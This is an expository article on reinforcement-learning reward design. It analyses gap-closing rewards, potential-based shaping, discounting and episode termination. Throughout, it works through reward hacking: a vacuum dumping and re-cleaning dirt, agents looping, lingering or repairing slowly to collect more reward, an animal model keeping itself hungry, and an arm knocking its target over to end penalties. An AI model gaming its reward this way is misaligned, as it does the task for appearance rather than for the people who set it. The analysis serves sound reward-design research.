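# Reward for closing a gap, and whether it gives an agent reason to keep the gap open

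## What it means to reward the closing of a gap

Many schemes reward an agent for reducing a deficit. A hungry animal gets relief by eating, and a simulated robot scores points by moving nearer to a target. If the reward arrives only while the deficit is shrinking, the agent may get more reward by keeping a deficit around than by getting rid of it. The usual example is an automatic vacuum cleaner. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook on artificial intelligence, describes one that is scored by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. A footnote adds that a clever machine would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. In a later edition, the machine cleans up the dirt, dumps it all back on the floor and cleans it up again. That edition suggests rewarding a clean floor instead, for example with one point for each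 clean square at each moment.

### The vocabulary

The example belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a machine learns what to do from numerical feedback. The vacuum cleaner is the agent, which perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A state is a description of the situation at one moment. In the textbook's smallest version, the world has two squares, so a state specifies which square the machine occupies and whether each square is dirty. The machine has a few possible actions, such as moving left, moving right and sucking up dirt, and after each action it receives a single number called a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. "If this square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other square" is a complete policy for the two-square world.

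The agent aims to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones discounted. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a section of an online textbook, explains that a discount factor of 0.9 can represent either a preference for early rewards or a 0.1 chance at every step that the agent leaves the game. Many tasks divide into episodes, which are runs with a beginning and an end, like the cleaner's shift. Termination is the end of an episode, after which the agent can earn no more reward in it.

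With these terms, we can calculate how much the vacuum cleaner gains by dumping dirt and picking it up again. Suppose picking up a load of dirt earns 1, dumping it earns 0, and each takes one step. A machine that cleans once and stops has a return of 1. A machine that alternates forever has a return of 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ²), or about 5.3 when γ is 0.9. The advantage shrinks to zero as γ does. It also requires that the machine can put dirt back. In one specification of the two-square world, the only actions are Left, Right and Suck, and clean squares stay clean, so no policy can make the floor dirty, whatever the reward.

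### The gap, and four ways to pay for closing it

Let D(s) be the gap in state s, defined as the distance from s to a target state. It is zero when the agent reaches the target. For the cleaner, D might be the number of dirty squares, and for a robot arm, the distance in metres from the gripper to the point it should reach.

Regulated quantities such as body temperature have a setpoint, or target value, and the designer can make D count any departure from it or only a shortfall. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) count any departure in their account of hunger and similar needs. Food moves a starving animal towards the setpoint and an overfed one away from it, so the same meal can earn a positive or a negative reward. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) also considers counting only a shortfall,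 which gives an agent that has eaten more than enough no reason to return to the threshold of hunger.

D also has to refer to the world, not to the agent's view of it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that a robot rewarded for not seeing any mess can close its eyes. This failure of reward design is different from an incentive to keep the gap open, because the robot corrupts the measurement of the gap and gains nothing from the gap being open.

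Write s for the state before an action and s′ for the state after it. The one-sided gap reward is

max(0, D(s) − D(s′)).

A reward for closing a gap adds to the agent's score for every unit by which the gap shrinks and subtracts nothing when the gap grows. A vacuum cleaner has this kind of reward if it earns points for picking up dirt and loses none for dumping it.

The two-sided gap reward drops the floor at zero:

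D(s) − D(s′).

An agent rewarded for closing a gap gains reward when the gap shrinks and loses the same amount if it grows back. Yoshida and colleagues use this form of reward. They define an animal's drive as a function of the distance between its internal state and the setpoint, and its reward as the fall in drive that an outcome produces.

Potential-based shaping is an addition to some other reward that defines the task. Designers use it when the task's own reward comes too rarely to guide a learner, as when a robot scores only on reaching the exit of a maze. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula as

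γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ is a number that estimates how good a state is. It pays for moves to more promising states, in amounts that leave the task's best policy unchanged. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that guarantee in 1999. In tasks with episodes it requires a potential of zero in every terminal state, because the scheme takes back on each step the potential it granted on the step before, and after the last step there is no further chance to do so. If Φ is simply −D, the formula becomes D(s) − γD(s′), which differs from the two-sided gap reward only by the factor γ.

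The level penalty is

−D(s′),

or some fixed multiple of it. It charges the agent at every step for the size of the gap that remains, and closing the gap earns nothing beyond an end to the charges. Farama Foundation's *Reach*, a standard simulated task in which a robot arm must bring its gripper to a random point and hold it there, offers this as its "dense" reward: at each step the arm receives the negative of the distance to the point. The textbook's remedy for the vacuum cleaner is the same thing with a constant added, since the number of clean squares is the total number of squares minus the dirty ones. The constant makes no difference so long as the machine's working life has a fixed length. The remedy still leaves one matter open: steady mediocre cleaning and energetic cleaning with long breaks can produce the same average cleanliness, and so the same score. Which of the two is preferable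 may look like a detail of housekeeping, but the later *Intelligent Agents* calls it "a deep philosophical question", akin to the choice between a safe, dull life and a reckless one of highs and lows.

The table shows how much the four forms differ over a single step. It gives the reward when the gap falls from 5 to 4, stays at 5, or grows from 4 to 5, with γ = 0.9 and Φ = −D.

| Reward | Gap falls, 5 to 4 | Gap stays at 5 | Gap grows, 4 to 5 |
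|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided gap reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-sided gap reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Potential-based shaping | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Level penalty | −4 | −5 | −5 |

The reward of 0.5 for standing still does not give an agent that maximises its discounted return a reason to leave the gap open. Standing still for ever at a gap of 5 gives a reward of 0.5 a step, which totals 5 after discounting, and closing the whole gap in one step also gives 5. The shaping reward therefore cancels out of the comparison, and the choice depends only on the task's own reward.

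### Four kinds of gap preservation

Gap preservation is any behaviour that keeps reward for repair available. The most conspicuous kind is reopening, in which the agent undoes its own work or causes new damage and is then rewarded for the repair. Dumping the dirt is an example. Reopening requires an action that enlarges the gap and a reward function that penalises the damage less than it rewards the repair. The one-sided gap reward meets the second condition because it doesn't penalise damage at all.

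An agent may instead close the gap slowly. The one-sided gap reward alone gives no reason to do this. Taking a gap from 10 to 0 earns 10 at any speed, and discounting favours closing it early. Delay earns more when the reward is a flat point for each step on which the gap shrinks, however little it shrinks. Closing the gap through ten small repairs then earns ten points before discounting, compared with one point for a single large repair. A trainer who praises every improvement equally gives a similar reward.

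The third kind is not finishing, where the agent closes only part of the gap. The incentive to do this is strongest when closing the gap completely ends the episode, because the agent then loses any reward it could have earned afterwards. A robot that steps back and forth just short of its goal is both reopening the gap and failing to finish. Under a level penalty, ending the episode stops the penalties, so the same termination rule gives the agent a reason to finish.

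Finally, an agent can seek out larger gaps without damaging anything. If a cleaner is rewarded for dirt collected and can choose its room, it does best to choose the dirtiest. Even the two-sided gap reward allows this if counting starts only after the choice, because it penalizes growth in the gap during the episode but not the size of the starting gap. The incentive is stronger in the model of Yoshida and colleagues. Under the settings they analyse, the same amount of food earns more reward the greater the deprivation. But an animal in that model is also penalized for becoming hungrier, so it would gain only from deprivation that escaped this penalty.

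### Three questions

Three claims about keeping a gap open are easy to confuse but need different evidence: that it earns more reward, that an agent will learn to do it, and that the agent wants the gap. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* combines all three when it describes a robot that is rewarded for cleaning up messes and "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". The clause states that creating work earns more reward, predicts that the robot may do it, and suggests a motive with the word "intentionally".

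Whether keeping the gap open would earn the most reward can be calculated from the reward function, the available actions, the discount factor and the rule for ending episodes, without training an agent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives an example of this kind in which a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The robot's reward function gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other two rooms together, while the owner's true values are 1 and 2. The robot therefore gets more reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner prefers the latter. In this example, the reward function can be exploited exactly when it ranks some two sets of rooms in the opposite order to the owner's values. The comparison of 5.3 with 1 for the vacuum cleaner is the same kind of argument. It shows what a perfect maximiser would do, and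 the textbook stipulates that its machine is one.

Real learners start without knowing the reward function, and they have to stumble on a rewarded behaviour before they can repeat it. *Reinforcement Learning Problem* describes a small game in which monsters can damage the agent and a repair station can mend it. Visiting the station seems useless until the agent learns, while trying to collect prizes, that damage is bad. Dumping dirt also earns nothing by itself. Whether a learner learns to keep a gap open is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence comes from training runs or, with animals and people, from observed behaviour.

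The two answers can agree. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained simulated agents to cross a small grid to a goal. In 20 runs, they added a one-sided gap reward for straight-line distance. They calculated that stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells was worth about 2.0 after discounting, the same order of magnitude as the reward for reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs learned the task, and the trained agents moved in loops in almost every test episode.

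In another condition, Khabibullaev and Dandekar used potential-based shaping, which gives looping essentially no advantage in discounted return, but 3 of 10 agents with a narrow field of view still got stuck in loops and never learned. Changing the potential to penalize standing still, which had earned a small reward, did not fix the problem. Two of 10 runs failed again, and the cause remains unknown. A loop that appears in training is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that looping was the policy with the highest return.

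*AI Finds A Way* (2026) concludes from a collection of anecdotes that agents often satisfy a task as defined but not as intended, and recommends distrusting any new objective even after extensive testing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that many agents learn to exploit flaws in their hand-written reward functions, including bugs in the training environment. These cases show that learners find loopholes, but they are a poor guide to how often, because few people write up the runs in which nothing odd happened. The cases also involve many kinds of reward besides those for closing a gap.

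A high score does not show that the agent wants the gap, because that depends on what goes on inside the agent. Russell and Norvig observe that the performance measure is not part of the agent's program. An outsider applies it, and a program can do well by it without any explicit knowledge of it, as a square-root routine does. A vacuum cleaner could likewise run a fixed routine of dumping and sucking up dirt without representing dirt as worth having. Changing the circumstances gives better evidence. An experimenter could remove the dumping action and see whether the machine finds another way to make a mess, which a fixed routine would not do. The experimenter could also stop rewarding the machine for sucking up dirt. If it went on dumping, it might want the mess for its own sake or might only be repeating a habit, and the experimenter would also have to examine its internal workings to tell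 which.

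## When reopening a gap pays: the mathematics of cycles

The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt does well because dumping carries no penalty. A tiny penalty might not stop it, but a large one would, and a floor with a single unit of dirt is enough to find the smallest penalty that does. The gap D is 1 when the floor is dirty and 0 when it is clean. The machine starts on a dirty floor, and at each step it can clean (which removes the unit), dump (which puts it back) or wait (which changes nothing). The discount factor γ is 0.9. The figures for this floor come from arithmetic on the definitions, not from an experiment.

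Cleaning earns 1 under both gap rewards. Dumping earns 0 under the one-sided gap reward and −1 under the two-sided gap reward. Potential-based shaping with Φ = −D gives 1 for cleaning, −0.9 for dumping and 0.1 for each step of waiting on a dirty floor. Under the level penalty, the machine loses 1 at every step that ends with the floor dirty. The table gives the return of three policies.

| Policy | One-sided | Two-sided | Potential-based | Level penalty |
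|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean once, then wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean and dump forever | 5.26 | 0.53 | 1 | −4.74 |
| Wait on the dirty floor forever | 0 | 0 | 1 | −10 |

The 5.26 is again the sum 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …. The two-sided figure is 1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + …, which equals 1/(1 + γ). Under potential-based shaping the cycle earns 1 − γ² + γ² − γ⁴ + γ⁴ − …, and everything after the first term cancels, leaving 1.

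Only the one-sided reward makes endless cleaning and dumping the best of these policies. The two-sided reward and the level penalty both favour cleaning once and then leaving the floor alone. Potential-based shaping, by design, favours none of the policies, so the task's own reward determines which is best.

### The smallest charge that stops the cycle

Suppose the machine receives a reward of 1 for closing the gap and a penalty of p for reopening it. On a clean floor, it can wait, which earns 0, or dump the dirt and clean it up again. Dumping brings the penalty p now, and cleaning brings the reward of 1 one step later, which is worth γ now. The cycle is therefore worth γ − p, so the machine gains from it exactly when p is less than γ.

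If one cycle pays, so does the next, and the machine should go on forever. Its return from a dirty floor is then

1 + γ(γ − p)/(1 − γ²).

With no charge this gives 5.26, and with a charge of 1 it gives 0.53. A charge of 0.9 gives 1, the same as cleaning once. Potential-based shaping sets the charge at this break-even point, and the two-sided reward sets it slightly higher.

The penalty needed to deter dumping depends on timing. If the machine needs five steps to clean up what it has dumped, the later reward is worth only γ⁵, or 0.59, when it dumps, and a penalty of 0.6 is enough to deter it. But if a penalty of 1 arrives two steps after the dumping, it counts for only 0.81 when the machine dumps. That is less than the 0.9 the machine expects from cleaning up, so it gains from the cycle again. The penalty also has to be larger if some dumping goes undetected. An inspector who catches half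 of all dumping has to impose a penalty of at least 1.8 for each case caught.

Penalties for movement reduce the profit from reopening a gap. Klassen's university lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) uses a row of states leading to a goal worth 100, with a penalty of 1 for each step and no discounting. To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1, and enough round trips earn more than any reward at the goal. In a well-known 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle rider rewarded for riding towards its goal rode in circles. In Klassen's example, an extra penalty of 1 on backward steps would remove the profit, even though the bonus is 3, because the ordinary penalties for the two steps offset the other 2.

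### Maximising reward as minimising the gap

The two-sided reward makes dumping unprofitable, and an agent that maximises it also minimises its gap over time. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proved this second result in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They study how the body regulates itself, so the gap is an animal's drive, but the proof takes only a few lines and assumes nothing about bodies.

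Write D₀ for the starting gap and D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on for the gaps after each step. The return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every gap after the first appears twice. The agent loses D₁ on the first step, when the gap arrives at that size, and earns γD₁ on the second step, when the gap departs from it. The two together come to −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way D₂ enters with −γ and then with +γ², which comes to −(1 − γ)γD₂. Collecting the terms gives

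return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever the agent discounts, so it can raise the return only by lowering the sum in brackets, which is the discounted total of all later gaps. A policy therefore maximizes the return exactly when it minimizes that total.

We can check this with the floor example. A machine that cleans and dumps forever leaves gaps of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Their discounted total is 4.74, and 1 − 0.1 × 4.74 is 0.53, which matches the table.

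Keramati and Gutkin state the result for paths that end at the setpoint, where the last gap is zero. The same identity holds on an endless path if the gap stays bounded, because discounting shrinks the leftover term to zero. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) proves a continuous-time version, in which the reward at each instant is minus the rate of change of the drive. Integration by parts shows that the value of a policy is the present drive plus ln(γ) times the discounted total of future drive. For γ = 0.9 the multiplier is about −0.105, close to the −0.1 of the stepwise version. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* derives a reward for turning a wider class of problems into ordinary reinforcement learning, and this is the same reward that Keramati and Gutkin had designed for the body.

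The theorem allows the agent to enlarge the gap only when doing so lowers the total deviation. Yoshida and colleagues give fever as an example. An infection sets off immune signals, and a rise in body temperature helps bring them back to normal. The animal moves away from its temperature setpoint for a while, but its total deviation ends up smaller than if it had stayed there. An agent that opens a gap may therefore be minimising total deviation, and an observer who sees only the opening cannot distinguish this from gap preservation.

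### What happens without discounting

If γ equals 1, the factor 1 − γ is zero and the later gaps drop out of the formula, leaving only the starting gap minus the final one. A machine that cleans the floor once earns 1, and so does a machine that cleans it fifty-one times and dumps the dirt fifty times in between, as long as it finishes with a clean floor. Such an agent has no reason to either take or avoid detours.

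Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with a walk in the hills. A walker has an hour to get from a drop-off point to a pick-up point, and scores by descending and loses equally by climbing. A walker who discounts the future should go down at once, stay at the bottom as long as possible and climb back at the last moment. Without discounting, every route between the two points scores the same, including one over the summit. Likewise, without discounting, two policies with the same net effect on an animal's body would have equal value even if one took the animal through dangerous, possibly fatal, states. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal has to discount future rewards for reward-seeking to keep it stable.

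The protection weakens as γ approaches 1. Under the two-sided reward, one round of dumping and cleaning lowers the machine's return by 1 − γ, valued at the moment of dumping. That is 0.1 when γ is 0.9, but 0.01 when γ is 0.99 and 0.001 when γ is 0.999. A very small extra reward for making a mess would therefore be enough to make a machine with γ close to 1 do it. If an emptier bag saved battery charge worth 0.02 each time, the machine with γ = 0.99 would start dumping again, even though the reward penalizes it in full for every unit of dirt it drops. Designers of learning agents often choose discount factors in this range, and Müller and Kudenko's experiments with neural networks, described below, use 0.99.

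Keramati and Gutkin add that their results hold for any form of discounting, such as the hyperbolic kind, in which the weight of a reward falls steeply at first and slowly afterwards. The algebra supports this, but each gap counts against the agent in proportion to the drop in the discount weight at that moment. Under exponential discounting, these drops are proportional to the weights themselves, so the agent minimises the usual discounted total. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the drops are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. The gap after one step then matters three times as much as the gap after two, where the weights alone would make it matter twice as much. The agent still has a reason to keep its gaps small, but the total it minimises discounts later gaps more steeply than the agent discounts later rewards.

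### Why the potential terms cancel

The theorem on potential-based shaping is older and more general. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) take any task with a reward R and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. The potential Φ can be any function of the state, but it must be bounded if the task goes on forever. The altered task has exactly the same optimal policies as the original.

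The reason is the one that made the terms cancel on the floor. Along any path, the added rewards come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

When the agent leaves a state, it loses whatever it gained by arriving there. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent doesn't choose its starting state. On the dirty floor −Φ(s₀) is 1, so every entry in the table's potential-based column is 1.

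Klassen's lecture gives a proof that works one decision at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the best return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. It equals the expected value of the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q available in the next state, a relation known as the Bellman equation. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the expectation add γΦ(s′) and take it away again. The result is

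Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × the largest value of Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)].

This is the Bellman equation of the altered task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, Φ(s), and doesn't change their ranking. Klassen points out that the same shift applies to every policy, not just the best one, so a policy that is nearly optimal in the altered task is equally close to optimal in the original.

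*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a survey, warns that the theorem is weaker than the claim that a cycle earns no shaping reward. The floor example shows the difference. A machine that starts on a dirty floor, cleans it and dumps the dirt is back where it began after two steps and has earned 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so this is a positive cycle by the plain definition. But a machine that waits on the dirty floor for two steps also earns 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, and so does a machine that takes any other two-step route from a dirty floor to a dirty floor. With discounting, the test of a cycle is whether it earns more than the alternatives, and under potential-based shaping the shaping reward never gives it that advantage.

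The two-sided reward fits into this scheme with a line of algebra:

D(s) − D(s′) = [D(s) − γD(s′)] − (1 − γ)D(s′).

The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping with Φ = −D, which adds the same constant to every policy's return. The rest is a level penalty of 1 − γ per unit of gap at each step. The two-sided reward therefore ranks policies the same way as a mild level penalty, and Keramati and Gutkin's theorem follows. Adding a two-sided gap reward to another task can also change which policy is best. Suppose a robot receives one for staying near its charging station, but its main job takes it elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the robot in effect loses 0.1 per metre from the station at every step, so if the reward for the job is small enough, the trip is no longer worthwhile.

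The one-sided reward equals the two-sided reward plus the size of every increase in the gap, which cancels the two-sided reward's penalty for that increase. All the gain from reopening a gap comes from these canceled penalties. In the floor example, the penalties canceled during endless dumping have a discounted total of 4.74, which raises the return from 0.53 to 5.26.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the task, any shaping reward that is not potential-based can make a bad policy look best. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is also harmless.) They trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that lack the potential-based form. Potential-based rewards are safe in every possible world, but a designer who knows the particular world may be able to use others safely. For example, the one-sided reward is not potential-based, but a machine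 in the two-square world that cannot make a clean floor dirty cannot exploit it by dumping.

Some recent methods use this freedom. Generalized Reward Matching, which Bahrpeyma describes, lets a designer give bonuses of almost any kind and then cancels each one with a later penalty before the episode ends. The penalty has to be larger than the bonus to make up for discounting. With γ = 0.9, cancelling a bonus of 1 two steps later takes a penalty of 1/γ², or 1.23.

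### Growth of the gap that nobody charges for

Reward and stability are equivalent only if every increase in the gap reduces the agent's reward, whatever caused the increase. A model of the body can easily miss some of these increases. Keramati and Gutkin define the reward of an outcome as D(H) − D(H + K), where H is the internal state and K is what the outcome adds to it, such as the glucose in a meal. In their formal model, only the outcome changes the state from one step to the next, so the definition captures every change. But a living body also burns energy between meals. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) includes such changes by defining reward as the whole difference in drive between one step and the next, and the continuous-time version does the same. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*,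 however, defines reward as the reduction in distance caused by the outcome. A modeller who follows that wording literally and then adds a metabolism will reward the animal for eating without penalising it for getting hungry.

An example with illustrative numbers, which come from none of these papers, shows how much this can matter. An animal burns one unit of energy per step and can then eat one unit or nothing. Its drive is D², where D is the number of units it is short of the setpoint, and it receives reward only for the change in drive that a meal causes.

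An animal that starts at the setpoint and eats at every step repeatedly goes from one unit short to none, and each meal earns a reward of 1² − 0² = 1. An animal that has let itself fall ten units short goes from ten to nine when it eats, and earns 10² − 9² = 19. It then burns a unit, returns to ten units short without a penalty, and earns 19 again at the next meal, so it gets nineteen times the reward for the same amount of food.

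Reaching that condition requires skipping nine meals, which is worthwhile even though the delay greatly reduces the return at γ = 0.9. Eating at every step has a return of 10. Fasting for nine steps and eating at every step from then on has a return of 0.9⁹ × 190, or about 74. Skipping a tenth meal would raise the reward per meal from 19 to 21 but postpone every meal by a step, and 0.9 × 21 is 18.9, slightly less than 19. This animal should therefore keep itself ten units short, and a more patient animal should keep itself even shorter of food.

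Penalizing depletion removes the incentive entirely. Near the setpoint, the animal then loses 1 as it gets hungry and regains 1 when it eats. At ten units short, it loses 19 and regains 19. The losses and gains cancel in both cases, so staying ten units short is as rewarding as staying near the setpoint. But to get ten units short the animal has to fast, and it never recovers the roughly 47 in discounted reward that it loses by fasting.

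The problem in the example comes from combining the missing charge with a squared drive, which makes food more rewarding the hungrier the animal is. If the drive were D instead of its square, each meal would earn 1 at any level of hunger, and fasting would only delay the reward. Keramati and Gutkin curve the drive deliberately, though, choosing its exponents so that deprivation makes food more rewarding, in line with experiments on rats. For a single need, their conditions allow a plain square.

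The animal in the example only has to hold back while its body reopens the gap. It doesn't have to harm itself actively. A designer who looks for agents that undo their own work would miss this behaviour, and a rule against dumping would not prevent it.

### Potentials that change during training

The shaping theorem assumes a fixed potential, but in practice designers often revise the potential as they go or derive it from what the agent has learned so far. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee can still hold when the potential changes. The agent's reward on arriving in a state must use the potential at that moment, and its loss on leaving must use the same value. The terms then cancel as before.

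If the potential used on arriving in a state differs from the one used on leaving it, the rewards around the cycle don't cancel. Suppose the machine dumps its dirt when the potential of a dirty floor is −1, and loses 0.9. Before its next move, the designer decides that dirt is worse than that and lowers the potential to −2. Cleaning now earns 2, which is worth 1.8 at the time of dumping, for a net gain of 0.9. If the new potential had already applied when the machine dumped the dirt, it would have lost 1.8 and the net gain would have been zero. A single revision allows only one such gain, but a potential that falls whenever the machine sits on dirt and recovers when the floor is clean would produce a gain on every cycle.

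Bahrpeyma describes a common way the mismatch arises. Many learning programs store past moves and train on them again later. If the program recalculates the arrival part of an old shaping reward with the current potential but leaves the departure part unchanged, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost. Recalculating both parts with the current potential is sound at any given moment, because the fixed-potential theorem applies, but the learner then faces a series of slightly different problems instead of one. The theorem does not cover how well it learns under those conditions.

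*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) presents a way for designers to give simple advice, such as "reward every step towards the goal", without creating cycles. The method trains a second set of estimates, one for each pair of state and action, on the negative of the advice and uses them as a changing potential. It was tested on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with the goal in the far corner and a bonus for every move right or down. Agents that received the bonus directly found a cycle that earned net reward, and they got worse at the task as training went on. When the bonus was given through the changing potential, agents reached the goal and learned faster than agents with no advice.

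The paper gives a proof that the method cannot change the best policy. It also shows that, once the second set of estimates has settled, the converted reward equals the original advice on average. These claims are hard to reconcile, because an agent that receives the designer's bonus on average also has, on average, the bonus's incentive to go round in circles. The proof corrects each action's value by the potential at the start of training, which is zero, but this is wrong for later choices, which carry the potential at that later time. That potential differs from one action to another. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) re-examined the method and found that it can change the best policy. The good results on the grid were real, but they came from 100 episodes of training and did not establish what the reward favours in the long run.

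Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the learner's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential. They prove that learning converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.05 when γ is 0.9. The final values differ from the unshaped ones by an amount that depends only on the state, so the ranking of actions in each state is unchanged. But in their tests on 40 Atari games, an η of about 2 gave the best overall results. The upper limit in the proof never exceeds 1, so the theorem doesn't cover those runs. The shaping may well have been harmless in them, but the only evidence for that is their scores.

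### Starting values

Even when the potential is fixed and the reward is calculated correctly, a learner can choose bad actions for a long time, because the theorem is about the best policy and a learner starts with guesses. In Q-learning, the usual method, the agent keeps an estimate of Q for every action in every state and corrects it a little after each experience. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimate.

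Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found that shaping is equivalent to changing a learner's initial value estimates. Suppose one learner receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and another does not but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. Given the same experiences, they make identical corrections at every step, because the second learner's higher initial estimates contribute the same amount to each correction as the shaping reward does. If they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, they also behave identically. Bahrpeyma cautions against extending the equivalence to learners that use neural networks. Where the equivalence holds, a shaping reward only influences what the learner explores first, and further experience can override that influence.

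A hint can still mislead a learner. With Φ = −D, waiting on the dirty floor earns 0.1. Suppose all the machine's estimates start at zero and it happens to wait on its first step. Its estimate for waiting rises above zero while its estimate for cleaning, which it has not tried, stays at zero, so it waits again. It keeps waiting until a random exploratory move makes it clean the floor. The problem is worse with larger gaps. Müller and Kudenko show that a negative potential rewards small steps in the wrong direction. At a gap of 10, an agent that lets the gap grow to 11 earns 10 − 9.9, or 0.1. Closing the gap to 9 would have earned 1.9, but the agent's estimates don't reflect that until it has tried it.

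The proposed remedy is to add a constant to the potential. In the floor example, raising Φ by 1 lowers every shaping reward by 0.1. Waiting on dirt then earns 0, cleaning earns 0.9, dumping earns −1, and keeping a clean floor clean earns −0.1 per step. All policies still have equal returns, now 0 instead of 1, so in theory the change makes no difference. But if the machine waits first, its estimate for waiting no longer rises, and it will prefer cleaning once it has tried it.

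Müller and Kudenko's experiments suggest that such details can decide whether a learner succeeds in a reasonable time. In one, an agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid using the best possible potential, the true value of each state. It learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, and more steadily when they started at 0.01. When they started at 1 or −1, it had still not learned the task after 100,000 steps. In a second set of runs, with a reward of 1 at the goal and none elsewhere, Müller and Kudenko varied both the starting estimates and the constant added to the potential. Only the combinations in which the two matched led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

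With a penalty of 1 for every step instead of a prize at the goal, even the matching constant did not always work. Some runs learned the task almost at once, but others got stuck moving in and out of a square unrelated to the goal. An earlier episode had run out of time there, and because the potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends, the shaping reward had made that square look like an excellent place to stop.

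## When finishing the task ends the reward

An agent that cannot reopen a gap may still earn more by leaving it open. Suppose a cleaning machine cannot make a mess. It earns 1 for every step it spends on duty and 50 for removing the last of the dirt, which ends its shift. The machine can earn more by putting off the last sweep, because each step of delay adds another 1.

### Lingering and finishing

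Let G be the reward for finishing, c the reward for each step of lingering, and γ the discount factor. Finishing at once returns G, while lingering forever returns c + γc + γ²c + …, which equals c/(1 − γ). With c = 1 and G = 50, lingering returns 100 when γ is 0.99, which is more than finishing returns, but only 20 when γ is 0.95. The two returns are equal when γ is 1 − c/G, or 0.98 here, so a small difference in γ can separate an agent that finishes immediately from one that never does.

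The machine gains nothing by compromising. If it lingers for n steps and then finishes, its return is

c/(1 − γ) + γⁿ(G − c/(1 − γ)),

which lies between the returns from the two extremes. A deadline changes the answer. If the shift closes after 100 steps whatever the state of the floor, the machine with γ = 0.99 does best to linger for 99 steps and clean on the last one. That returns about 81.5, compared with 63.4 for lingering throughout and 50 for finishing at once.

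A designer can make finishing attractive by raising G above c/(1 − γ), though at γ = 0.999 G would have to be more than 1,000 times c. Alternatively, the designer could let the machine keep receiving c after it finishes. Finishing at once would then return 50 + 99 = 149, against 100 for lingering. So the incentive to linger depends on both the reward for lingering and the convention that nothing after the end of an episode has any value.

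### Closing the gap slowly

A fixed reward of 1 for every step on which the gap shrinks favours slow repair, even with discounting. Closing a gap of ten one unit at a time gives a return of 1 + γ + … + γ⁹, which is about 9.56 at γ = 0.99, while closing it in one step gives 1. A lower γ doesn't reverse this, because both agents get 1 on the first step and only the slow one gets more later. If the agent can make its steps as small as it likes, it can halve the gap each time and never close it, for a return of 100 at γ = 0.99.

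Under the flat scheme, a completion bonus has to exceed γ/(1 − γ) to make the single large step the better choice. This threshold is 99 at γ = 0.99, and it doesn't depend on how many steps the slow route takes. A simpler fix is to reward the agent in proportion to how much the gap shrinks, as the one-sided gap reward does. The flat scheme also describes a human trainer whose praise for each good move keeps an agent from reaching the goal, and a language model that reasons at greater length because every step of reasoning earns some reward.

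### Failing in order to stop the charges

A level penalty gives the agent a reason to end the episode, and failing may be the quickest way to do it. Suppose a robot arm starts 10 centimetres from its target, moves 1 centimetre per step, and after each step loses one point for every centimetre that remains. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it loses about 43.8 points by reaching the target. If it can end the episode immediately by knocking the target off the table, it loses only 10. A penalty for failure would have to exceed 33.8 points to make reaching the target the better choice, and an arm that started further away would need a larger one.

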